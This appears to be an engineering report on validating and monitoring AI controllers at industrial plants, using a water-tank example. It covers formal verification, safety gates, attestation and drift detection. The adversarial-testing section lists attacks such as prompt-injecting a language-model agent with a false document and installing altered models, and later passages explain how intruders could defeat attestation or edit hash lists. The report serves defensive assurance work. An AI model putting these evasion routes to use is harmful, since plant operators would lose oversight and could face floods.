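The number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard a controller is to verify. The spacecraft's motion is fairly simple, but its speed limit depends on its distance in a way the tools handle badly. Training seems to matter more than size. The two robot controllers have the same size and task, but the tool CORA verified the one trained on ranges of inputs about 180 times faster than the other. A plant owner who wants a proof should therefore discuss this with the supplier before training begins.

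Some proofs cover only part of the original problem. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart only after its developers shrank each range of starting conditions to 40 per cent of its original width. Such a proof can still be valuable because it gives the plant an exact validated operating range, and the AI can hand over to the fallback controller when conditions leave that range.

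Sasaki and colleagues report that one tool was much faster than in the 2025 competition, but that the tools solved almost the same set of problems. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests a newer tool that looks promising on 12 cases from the 2025 competition, converted so that time advances in fixed steps. The new tool solved ten, while the best existing tool solved eight. It took half a second on the car-following problem, where two older tools of a similar type took 12 and 111 seconds. A proof for one mathematical version of a plant doesn't automatically hold for another. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor problem, although CORA had verified its continuous version in the competition.

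These methods should easily handle a small network that controls one tank, but probably not one that controls a distillation column with dozens of interacting temperatures and flows, and certainly not a language model. Tools can handle larger networks if they ignore the process being controlled and check only the network's outputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes image networks with up to 68 million parameters, while the networks in its benchmarks on the stability and safety of control systems have between 275 and about 4,000. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), scale is only one of the open problems. Engineers can express only some kinds of requirement in a form the tools accept, and for reinforcement learning they also need a correct and useful model of the environment.

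The tank calculation also assumes the worst possible demand at every step, which may be too pessimistic. Engineers can instead calculate the probability of overflow. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which covers processes with random behaviour, includes a heated tank and a sewage system among its benchmarks.

### Why the gate is easier to prove safe

A proof about a neural network covers only one model, so engineers have to repeat it after every retraining. The main proof for the tank's gate is just the reasoning behind its rule, h + 60q ÷ 10 ≤ 4.5. That reasoning already assumes that the AI fails at the worst moment, so the proof holds for any AI, including a language model or a model that an attacker has altered, as long as the level reading, the pump's flow and the fallback controller's closing time are correct.

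Engineers also have to show that the gate's program follows the rule for every input. Suppose a failed sensor sends an error that the program stores as "not a number". In most programming languages, checking whether this value is greater or less than another always returns "false". A program that refuses requests when the predicted level is above 4.5 m would then admit every request, while one that admits requests only when the level is at or below 4.5 m would refuse them all. The two versions behave identically with ordinary readings, so tests without a failed sensor wouldn't reveal the difference.

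The fallback controller is also a better target for testing than the AI because it only has to close a valve. Engineers can prove the properties that Sha requires of it and measure how long the valve takes to close.

Smith (2026) points out in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that, until recently, such proofs were too expensive for nearly everyone. That is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points. They show that programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal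 check on any input under 64 MB.

A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, according to *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, and no engineer could review that by hand. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs instead. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this is enough because a proof checker is a small program that people have verified, and it rejects any invalid proof. It therefore doesn't matter if the language model sometimes writes nonsense. The work also exposed an image decoder fault that ordinary tests had missed. The fault appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

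The results don't transfer directly to a plant. They apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a modelled version of Linux, and many PLCs run quite different software. More importantly, a gate can be unsafe without ever crashing, for example if it always allows full inflow. To prove that the gate is safe, engineers have to write its rule as a formal specification. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must write a specification for any program before AI can prove anything about it, and that verified software may still behave in ways its designers didn't anticipate.

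The tank's rule is short, which should also make it easier for AI to find mistakes in the program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each a case of software breaking a rule it should have followed. Claude Mythos 5 used informal correctness proofs to find eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when researchers supplied the rule. Newer Claude models recognised many of the older bugs without seeing the code, so both totals may be too high, but that doesn't explain the gap between them.

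### Testing against an adversary

Adversarial testers try to make the AI cause harm and check whether the protections prevent it. They have to choose the test conditions as an attacker would. Thermos suggests testing stale and corrupted data, manipulated sensor values, abnormal process states, lost communications, altered models and unauthorised changes to settings. The plant should run these tests on real controllers connected to a simulated tank, so that a successful attack does not cause a real flood.

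The pass criteria should be physical limits and deadlines wherever possible. An AI component that detects 95 per cent of false readings could still overfill a tank because of a single one it missed.

| Aim of the test | Pass criterion on the tank |
|---|---|
| Mislead the AI with false level readings | The true level stays at or below 4.5 m |
| Cut off or delay its data | The fallback controller shuts the inflow within 60 seconds of the first missed reading |
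| Install an unapproved model | The server rejects the file and the tank keeps supplying users |
| Mislead a language-model agent with a false document | No setpoint leaves its permitted range, and the operator can see which document the agent used |
| Make the AI wear out the pump | Pump starts stay within the hourly limit |

The AI can pass even if it makes bad decisions while under attack, such as choosing an unsuitable inflow, as long as the gate or another protection limits the result. This is a fairer test of the AI and more relevant to the owner, who mainly wants to avoid a flood.

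A failed test is clear evidence of a problem, and the team should fix the underlying weakness instead of blocking only the example the testers found. A pass is harder to interpret, because the system may be strong or the testers may have had little time, little skill or no knowledge of water tanks. The 3 ÷ n rule doesn't apply because the attempts aren't a random sample of what future attackers will try. It is reasonable to ask for testers who didn't build the system and to give them its full design, since a patient intruder may eventually obtain that design.

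### Thermos's four-part scheme

These tests produce different kinds of evidence, and somebody has to combine them. In July 2026, Thermos proposed a validation scheme with four parts:

1. **Architecture and control verification.** Assessors check that the plant's security design includes the AI's data flows, permissions, model store, update path and suppliers.
2. **Operational behaviour validation.** They test whether the AI does its job reliably under representative conditions, and whether operators can see its assumptions and uncertainty.
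3. **Adversarial testing.** They find out whether bad data, altered models or other interference can mislead it.
4. **Deployment assurance and continuous monitoring.** After installation, staff check whether the earlier evidence still applies.

The scheme comes from Palindrome Technologies, a testing firm that would benefit if more owners commissioned independent tests. Its main argument is still sensible. An owner shouldn't give an AI control on the basis of one accuracy figure, a pilot project or a supplier's assurance. For the tank, an excellent demand forecast would satisfy much of the scheme's second part but none of the first or third.

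Under Thermos, the amount of evidence required also depends on the consequences of a wrong output, so an AI that only advises needs less than one that acts by itself. But Thermos gives no figures for how much is enough, so two assessors could follow it and still disagree about whether three months of silent running justifies giving the AI control of the pump. An owner who uses it should add limits like those in the stage table.

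Owners may want to save money by having a language model prepare some of the evidence. Thermos cites research in which AI-written risk assessments under IEC 62443 varied in their threat scenarios, zones and target security levels. Such documents could be useful drafts, but an expert still has to review them.

### An assurance case for the tank

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use. The tank's owner might claim, for example, that with the AI setting the inflow, the tank will overflow no more than once in 2,000 years.

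| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| If the level reading is correct, the gate keeps the water below the safety trip | Proof of the rule and program; 300 timed handovers | Somebody may install a larger pump |
| A wrong reading lets the water reach the trip at most once in ten years | Failure records for two independent gauges | The same dirt or fitting error may affect both |
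| The safety system fails at most once in 200 times it is needed | SIL 2 calculation and regular tests | Poor maintenance |
| No attacker can defeat the gate and the safety system together | Separate zones; adversarial tests | Nobody can test every attack |

If the first three steps hold, overflows occur at most once in 10 × 200 = 2,000 years. This argument deliberately relies little on the AI's own reliability. Without the gate, the owner would have to show by counting trips that the AI causes no more than one in ten years, which would take 30 years without a trip. The gate lets the owner use failure records for level gauges instead, which many plants have collected for decades. The owner still needs the AI's test results to decide whether it saves enough electricity to be worth installing.

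The fourth step is the weakest. Multiplying 10 by 200 is valid only if the gate and the safety system fail independently. That is plausible when the failures come from worn-out parts, but not when an intruder sets out to disable both. Neither more hours of testing nor a certificate for either system would fix this step.

The overflow pipe described earlier would help much more, because it doesn't depend on any computer and an inspector can check it on site.

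Whoever writes an assurance case naturally looks for evidence that supports it. Before the AI gets control of the pump, the owner should therefore ask someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument, starting with the fourth step.

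## Keeping the evidence valid during operation

Even an assurance case that survives an outsider's criticism describes the plant as it was during the tests. Suppose the tank's AI passes every test in March and takes control of the pump. A year later, the pump has worn, a housing estate has opened downstream, the supplier has sent two updates, and the night shift no longer checks the second gauge. Much of the owner's original evidence no longer applies to the system as it now operates.

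### Why test results expire

Some changes come from the plant itself. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes how they affect soft sensors, which are models that estimate something a plant can't measure continuously, such as product quality. Engineers validate a soft sensor before use, but its estimates can become inaccurate when an instrument ages, the feedstock changes or staff service the equipment. Collecting new samples, analysing them in a laboratory and retraining the model may take hours or days, and the wrong estimates can affect control and alarms in the meantime.

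*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. A new factory downstream of the tank would change demand abruptly, while a pump that is wearing out would deliver slightly less each month. Garden watering raises demand every summer, so a model retrained only on winter data will be wrong again in June.

An owner who keeps updating a model without validating each new version will soon be running a model that nobody has tested. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to keep refining models with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment.

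Evidence can become outdated even when neither the plant nor the model changes. Suppose operators in training refused eight out of ten bad recommendations when the AI was new, but refuse only three out of ten a year later. They now let through seven out of ten instead of two, which is 3.5 times as many.

The owner therefore has to keep rechecking five things. The intervals here are only illustrative.

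| What to recheck | Check on the tank | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The running model is the approved one | Attestation of the inference server | At start-up, then every hour |
| The inputs are sound | Age of each reading; agreement between the two gauges | Every reading |
| Conditions are inside the validated operating range | Comparison with the conditions in the tests | Before each 15-minute plan |
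| The AI is still accurate | Forecast demand against what users drew | After each plan, with a weekly review |
| Its authority matches the evidence | Review of all of these, and of how operators handle bad advice | Every three months and after any change |

### Proving which model is running

The inference server checks the signature on its model file, but an intruder who controls the server can make it skip the check. Remote attestation lets a second computer find out what the server has loaded. As *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains, it builds on checks that a computer makes while starting up. On the tank, it could work like this:

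1. As the server starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. The last hashes cover the model file and its settings. This is called measured boot.
2. A security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), stores the hashes in a form that later software can add to but not rewrite.
3. A verifier in the control zone sends the server a random number.
4. The TPM signs the stored values together with that number.
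5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with those of the approved model. If they differ, the PLC hands the pump to the fallback controller.

The random number stops an intruder from saving a good report and sending it again after changing the model. *Peacock* (2026) describes the number as a guarantee of freshness.

A passed check is evidence that the server started with approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to a very different use of AI, the strength of that evidence depends on the protected hardware, an up-to-date list of approved values and trust in the hardware's manufacturer. If staff forget to revise the list after a legitimate update, the verifier will reject a good model.

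An intruder could also change the model after the check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this weakness in systems that verify a model on the main processor and then run it on a graphics processor. *AttestLLM* (2025) repeats the check while a language model is running. A timer in a protected part of the device regularly triggers a test of a few of the model's layers, and the device resets if the test fails. The tank's model is probably small enough to check in full each time.

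The owner can't attest a model that runs on a supplier's servers unless the supplier supports attestation. A weaker alternative is to send the model the same test cases every day and look for changes in its answers. This works poorly for language models, whose answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

### Comparing live data with training data

Attestation can't detect drift, because the approved model stays the same while the plant changes. A drift test compares recent data with the training data. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a template for recording how an industrial model performs. It suggests two measures for comparing training data with test scenarios, and both also work on live data.

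The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of readings below each value in the two datasets and takes the largest difference. Suppose 90 per cent of demand readings in the tank's training data were below 0.010 m³/s, but only 60 per cent of last month's were. If the gap is no wider at any other value, the result is 0.30. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which readings would have to move for the two datasets to match. If every reading rises by 0.003 m³/s, the distance is 0.003 m³/s, which an engineer can read directly as a difference in water demand.

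Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a difference matters. With a year of 15-minute readings for training and a month of live ones, a gap of 3 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions would be significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, even if it had no practical effect. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds are unworkable for industrial data because it fluctuates constantly. It compares each new block of data with a baseline, then checks how unusual the difference is relative to those of earlier blocks. This method adapts to a noisy plant, but it could miss slow drift, because the earlier differences used for comparison may already include some of that drift.

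A drift test on the inputs also misses changes in how the inputs relate to demand. If a factory moves its cleaning from noon to midnight, the calendar and weather data look the same, but demand at those hours changes.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Out-of-range detection can check current conditions without the block of data that drift tests need. The simplest version sets an allowed range for each sensor, but it misses unusual combinations of normal values, such as high demand at 3 a.m. Windmann and colleagues suggest kernel density estimation instead. It places a small hill over every training point and adds up the heights, so a combination far from all the training points gets a low total.

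Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, tested a learned detector on arc welding. Their model uses current and voltage to predict whether a weld is satisfactory. It also predicts how each signal will continue, and the detector treats a signal as unfamiliar when the model predicts it badly. They trained the model on 48,758 welding cycles from overlapping sheets and tested it on 104,531 cycles from T-shaped joints.

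The practical aim was to use fewer labels, because inspectors have to cut a weld open to judge it. In a simulated deployment of 53 steps, the detector triggered an update at only 17, which reduced labelling by 67.9 per cent. Between steps 10 and 15, the model did worse than one updated at every step, but after step 20 it did about as well. A model without updates got steadily worse.

The detector was weaker than this suggests. It scored 0.35, and by the paper's formula a score of 0.33 means the model does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar welds. Hahn and colleagues also didn't compare their method with 17 evenly spaced updates, which might have worked just as well.

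### Seven months at a sintering plant

Drift had a large effect in a study of a Chinese plant that sinters iron ore, baking fine ore into lumps for a blast furnace. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (Zhao, Yang and Wang, 2026) used about seven months of records, divided into 2,283 two-hour production cycles. The models predicted five measures of chemical quality, such as iron content, which otherwise come from delayed laboratory tests. Zhao and colleagues tested each method on shuffled data, which largely removes drift, and then on data in its real order.

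| Method | Average error, shuffled | Average error, real order |
|---|---|---|
| DA-MSDL, the new method | 1.09% | 1.18% |
| Ventingformer | 1.25% | 2.79% |
| OB-ISSID | 1.31% | 13.57% |
| LSTM | 1.44% | 4.23% |
| Transformer | 1.65% | 2.25% |
| GRU-PLS | 1.74% | 4.61% |

OB-ISSID ranked third in the shuffled results but did worst in real conditions. Shuffling also splits neighbouring cycles between the training and test data, which makes the test easier, so drift may not explain the whole difference. Windmann and colleagues recommend splitting industrial data by time for this reason.

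DA-MSDL compares the last five cycles with the cycles it last adapted to, and uses three thresholds to classify drift as mild, moderate or severe. It retrains only the model's final layer for mild drift, the upper layers as well for moderate drift, and the whole model for severe drift. Because new laboratory results arrive late, it adds older cycles that resemble the current ones to the retraining data.

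Even this method has limited accuracy. On average it explained about 23 per cent of the variation in the five measures, and for iron content it did worse than always predicting the period's average. Its percentage errors look small partly because iron content hardly varies. Each adaptation also creates a model that nobody has tested. An untested model may be acceptable for producing a quality estimate that a person reads, but not for setting a valve.

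### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around a forecast and, under one assumption, guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, explain the standard method. Engineers train the model on one part of the data and keep another part, the calibration set, for measuring its errors. They sort the n calibration errors from smallest to largest. For a range that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, they take the error at position k:

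k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

If that error is q, the range runs from the forecast minus q to the forecast plus q.

Suppose nine of the tank's demand forecasts were wrong by 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.2 litres per second. For 80 per cent coverage, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth error is 1.9. A forecast of 8 litres per second gets a range of 6.1 to 9.9. An error of 1.9 litres per second moves the level by 17 cm over a 15-minute plan, which gives the gate and the operator a rough measure of how reliable the plan is. A range with 99 per cent coverage needs at least 99 calibration errors.

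The method works because a new error, ranked by size with the nine old ones, is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it has an 80 per cent chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest old error. This requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the cases is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption. If the housing estate adds 3 litres per second to demand, most true values will fall above the range. The range stays as narrow as before, so the operator sees no sign of the problem.

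Stocker and colleagues show that ordinary dependence between neighbouring readings does little harm if the process is otherwise stable, but their guarantees offer limited protection against drift. Some newer methods give recent errors more weight or replace old errors with new ones. Another adjusts its target after each result, so repeated misses widen the range.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how drift affected conformal predictions in eight supply-chain tasks. The models were trained on data from before February 2020 and tested on data from after July 2020, during the pandemic. Their predictions were meant to include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. This coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another.

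Standard drift tests flagged all eight tasks, but their results were almost uncorrelated with the loss of coverage. Heavy dependence on a single input was a better warning sign, though mainly for one family of models and much less for neural networks. Widening the prediction ranges restored coverage but made the ranges much less informative. The data were business records, so the numbers won't transfer to a plant, but the results suggest that a drift alarm is a reason to check accuracy and doesn't show how much harm the drift has done.

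Conformal methods can also detect drift. If nothing has changed, a new error has a 1 in 100 chance of being larger than all 99 calibration errors. *WATCH* (2025) explains how such results count as evidence of drift, and a monitor can combine many of them into a running test.

The running test can raise many false alarms when forecasts overlap. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts that look 96 steps ahead and start one step apart, so neighbouring forecasts share 95 of their 96 values. One bad reading then affects dozens of forecast errors. In a simulation without drift, the test raised false alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast used fresh data, and in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped. The tank's 15-minute plans don't overlap, so they avoid this problem.

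### When the truth arrives late

The tank's owner can check a demand forecast after 15 minutes. A prediction that a generator will fail within 30 days takes up to a month to check, and if staff replace the suspect part in that time, nobody can tell whether the generator would have failed.

Suppose an AI flags 20 pump bearings in a year, staff replace them all, and none fails. If the plant used to lose two bearings a year, it would have about a one in seven chance of a year without failures even if the AI and the replacements made no difference. Inspecting the removed bearings would give better evidence. If 12 were badly worn and eight were nearly new, the AI is useful but causes many early replacements. On less critical pumps, staff could also leave some flagged bearings in place and monitor them closely.

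Until staff can find out whether the AI's outputs were correct, they can look for unusual ones. In the example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, software uses statistical process control to find outliers in the downtime that a maintenance AI predicts. This check would show that the AI had suddenly started to flag five bearings a week, but not whether the bearings were worn.

### Learning a fault as normal

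A model that keeps learning can hide a slow fault. Suppose the tank's AI relearns demand every night from the previous seven days, and a pipe beyond the outflow meter starts to leak. The leak grows by 0.0001 m³/s each day. The AI counts the leak as demand, and because its data are on average four days old, its forecast is only 0.0004 m³/s too low. An alarm set to sound when the forecast is off by 0.001 m³/s stays silent, even after 50 days, when the plant is losing 432 m³ a day.

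A frozen copy of the original model would set off the same alarm after ten days. Han and colleagues found the same effect with three forecasting models on five public datasets of electricity, traffic and weather readings. After they introduced a lasting change, a monitor that used the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. It raised none when it used the errors of the version that kept learning. The matching 45 runs without a change produced no false alarms.

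When the true values arrived as late as they would in practice, the version that kept learning made worse forecasts than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons. But Han and colleagues tested only one learning method in depth, and another did better on most of the datasets.

A frozen copy can show that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on a simulated steel rolling mill built from real measurements. The mill switched between four products, and a bearing failed partway through. Four standard detectors, trained on the main product, flagged both the new products and the failure. A system that adapts to every such change would learn to treat the failure as another product.

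The proposed solution is to show an expert how the adapted model uses each sensor. When the model adapted to the failure, the influence of motor current and torque at the damaged part of the mill clearly changed. An attempt to automate this judgement also flagged two undamaged parts, so a person is still needed to make it. For the tank, staff could compare the outflow with customers' meters before letting the AI learn a higher demand.

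### Reducing authority and retesting

When a check fails, the plant should reduce the AI's authority before anyone has found the cause. It is difficult to do this for real trouble without also reacting to noise. As a rule of thumb, *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining only when a measure exceeds its threshold several times in a row, and the same rule suits decisions to reduce authority.

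Suppose chance alone pushes the tank's forecast error over its threshold in 5 per cent of plans. With 96 plans a day, withdrawing the AI every time would mean about five withdrawals daily. Three breaches in a row would happen by chance about once in 83 days if the errors were independent, but bad forecasts tend to cluster, so false withdrawals would probably be more frequent. The rule takes 45 minutes to react, which is acceptable for drift because the gate handles faster dangers.

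The AI might then lose direct control of the inflow and be limited to setpoints below 3.5 m. A failed attestation is more serious, and the fallback controller should take over the pump immediately.

Automatic responses can also do harm. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a brief disturbance in the weather data triggered a response that partly reset the learning model. With two of the three forecasting models, the errors then grew out of control. Switching to a simple controller that engineers have tested 300 times is much safer than letting software repair a running model.

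*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* proposes a milder response for soft sensors. A language model reads shift logs and maintenance records, judges what has changed and corrects the sensor's estimate within a fixed limit. If the records are unclear or conditions are too unfamiliar, it reduces the correction or returns to the original estimate. An attacker could plant a false maintenance note, but the limit would cap the resulting error.

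The amount of retesting should depend on what the change could affect:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Security patch on the server, same model | Attestation values, timing and handover to the fallback controller |
| Retraining with the same design | Recorded data, all simulated scenarios, then silent running beside the old model |
| Larger pump | The gate's rule and the simulator first, then every stage |
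| New model design | Every stage |

Thapa and colleagues note that a plant that runs continuously has little time for tests. Its supplier may also control the model. Silent running helps because it doesn't interrupt production.

The owner should also use live data to update the assurance case. The tank's case assumes that a wrong reading lets the water reach the safety trip at most once in ten years. If that is true, the chance of at least one such trip in the first year is at most about 10 per cent, and of two or more about 0.5 per cent. The owner should investigate after one such trip and, after a second in that year, treat the assumption as false and withdraw the AI until somebody has corrected the case.

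### Valid access and correct decisions

Zero trust also involves continuous validation, but it validates access. An AI whose demand forecast has drifted would still pass every access check, so an owner buying a product that promises "continuous validation" should ask what it validates.

Attestation can strengthen the access checks, since a plant can refuse access to a server that runs an unapproved model.

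### What monitoring costs and how it fails

Suppose each of the five checks gives one false alarm a month and each alarm takes an engineer half a day. That adds up to 30 working days a year, which could easily cost more than the electricity the AI saves on one tank. The cost is easier to justify for a distillation column or for 50 similar tanks that share monitoring. For a single tank, a timer that fills it at night may be better.

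Monitors can also fail unnoticed, because a crashed drift test raises no alarms, just like a healthy one in a stable plant. An attacker who can edit the stored training data can make live data appear to match it, and one who can edit the list of approved hashes can get a different model accepted. Those files need at least as much protection as the model.

It is also uncertain which monitor to use, because no method was consistently best in the comparison of thirty detectors that Blakely cites, and the ranking depended on both the measure and the process. So each plant has to test its own monitors. Once a month, staff could feed them a copy of the live data with a known fault added, such as a level reading that slowly drifts by 0.2 m. If the alarm doesn't sound in time, the AI should lose authority until somebody has repaired the monitor.
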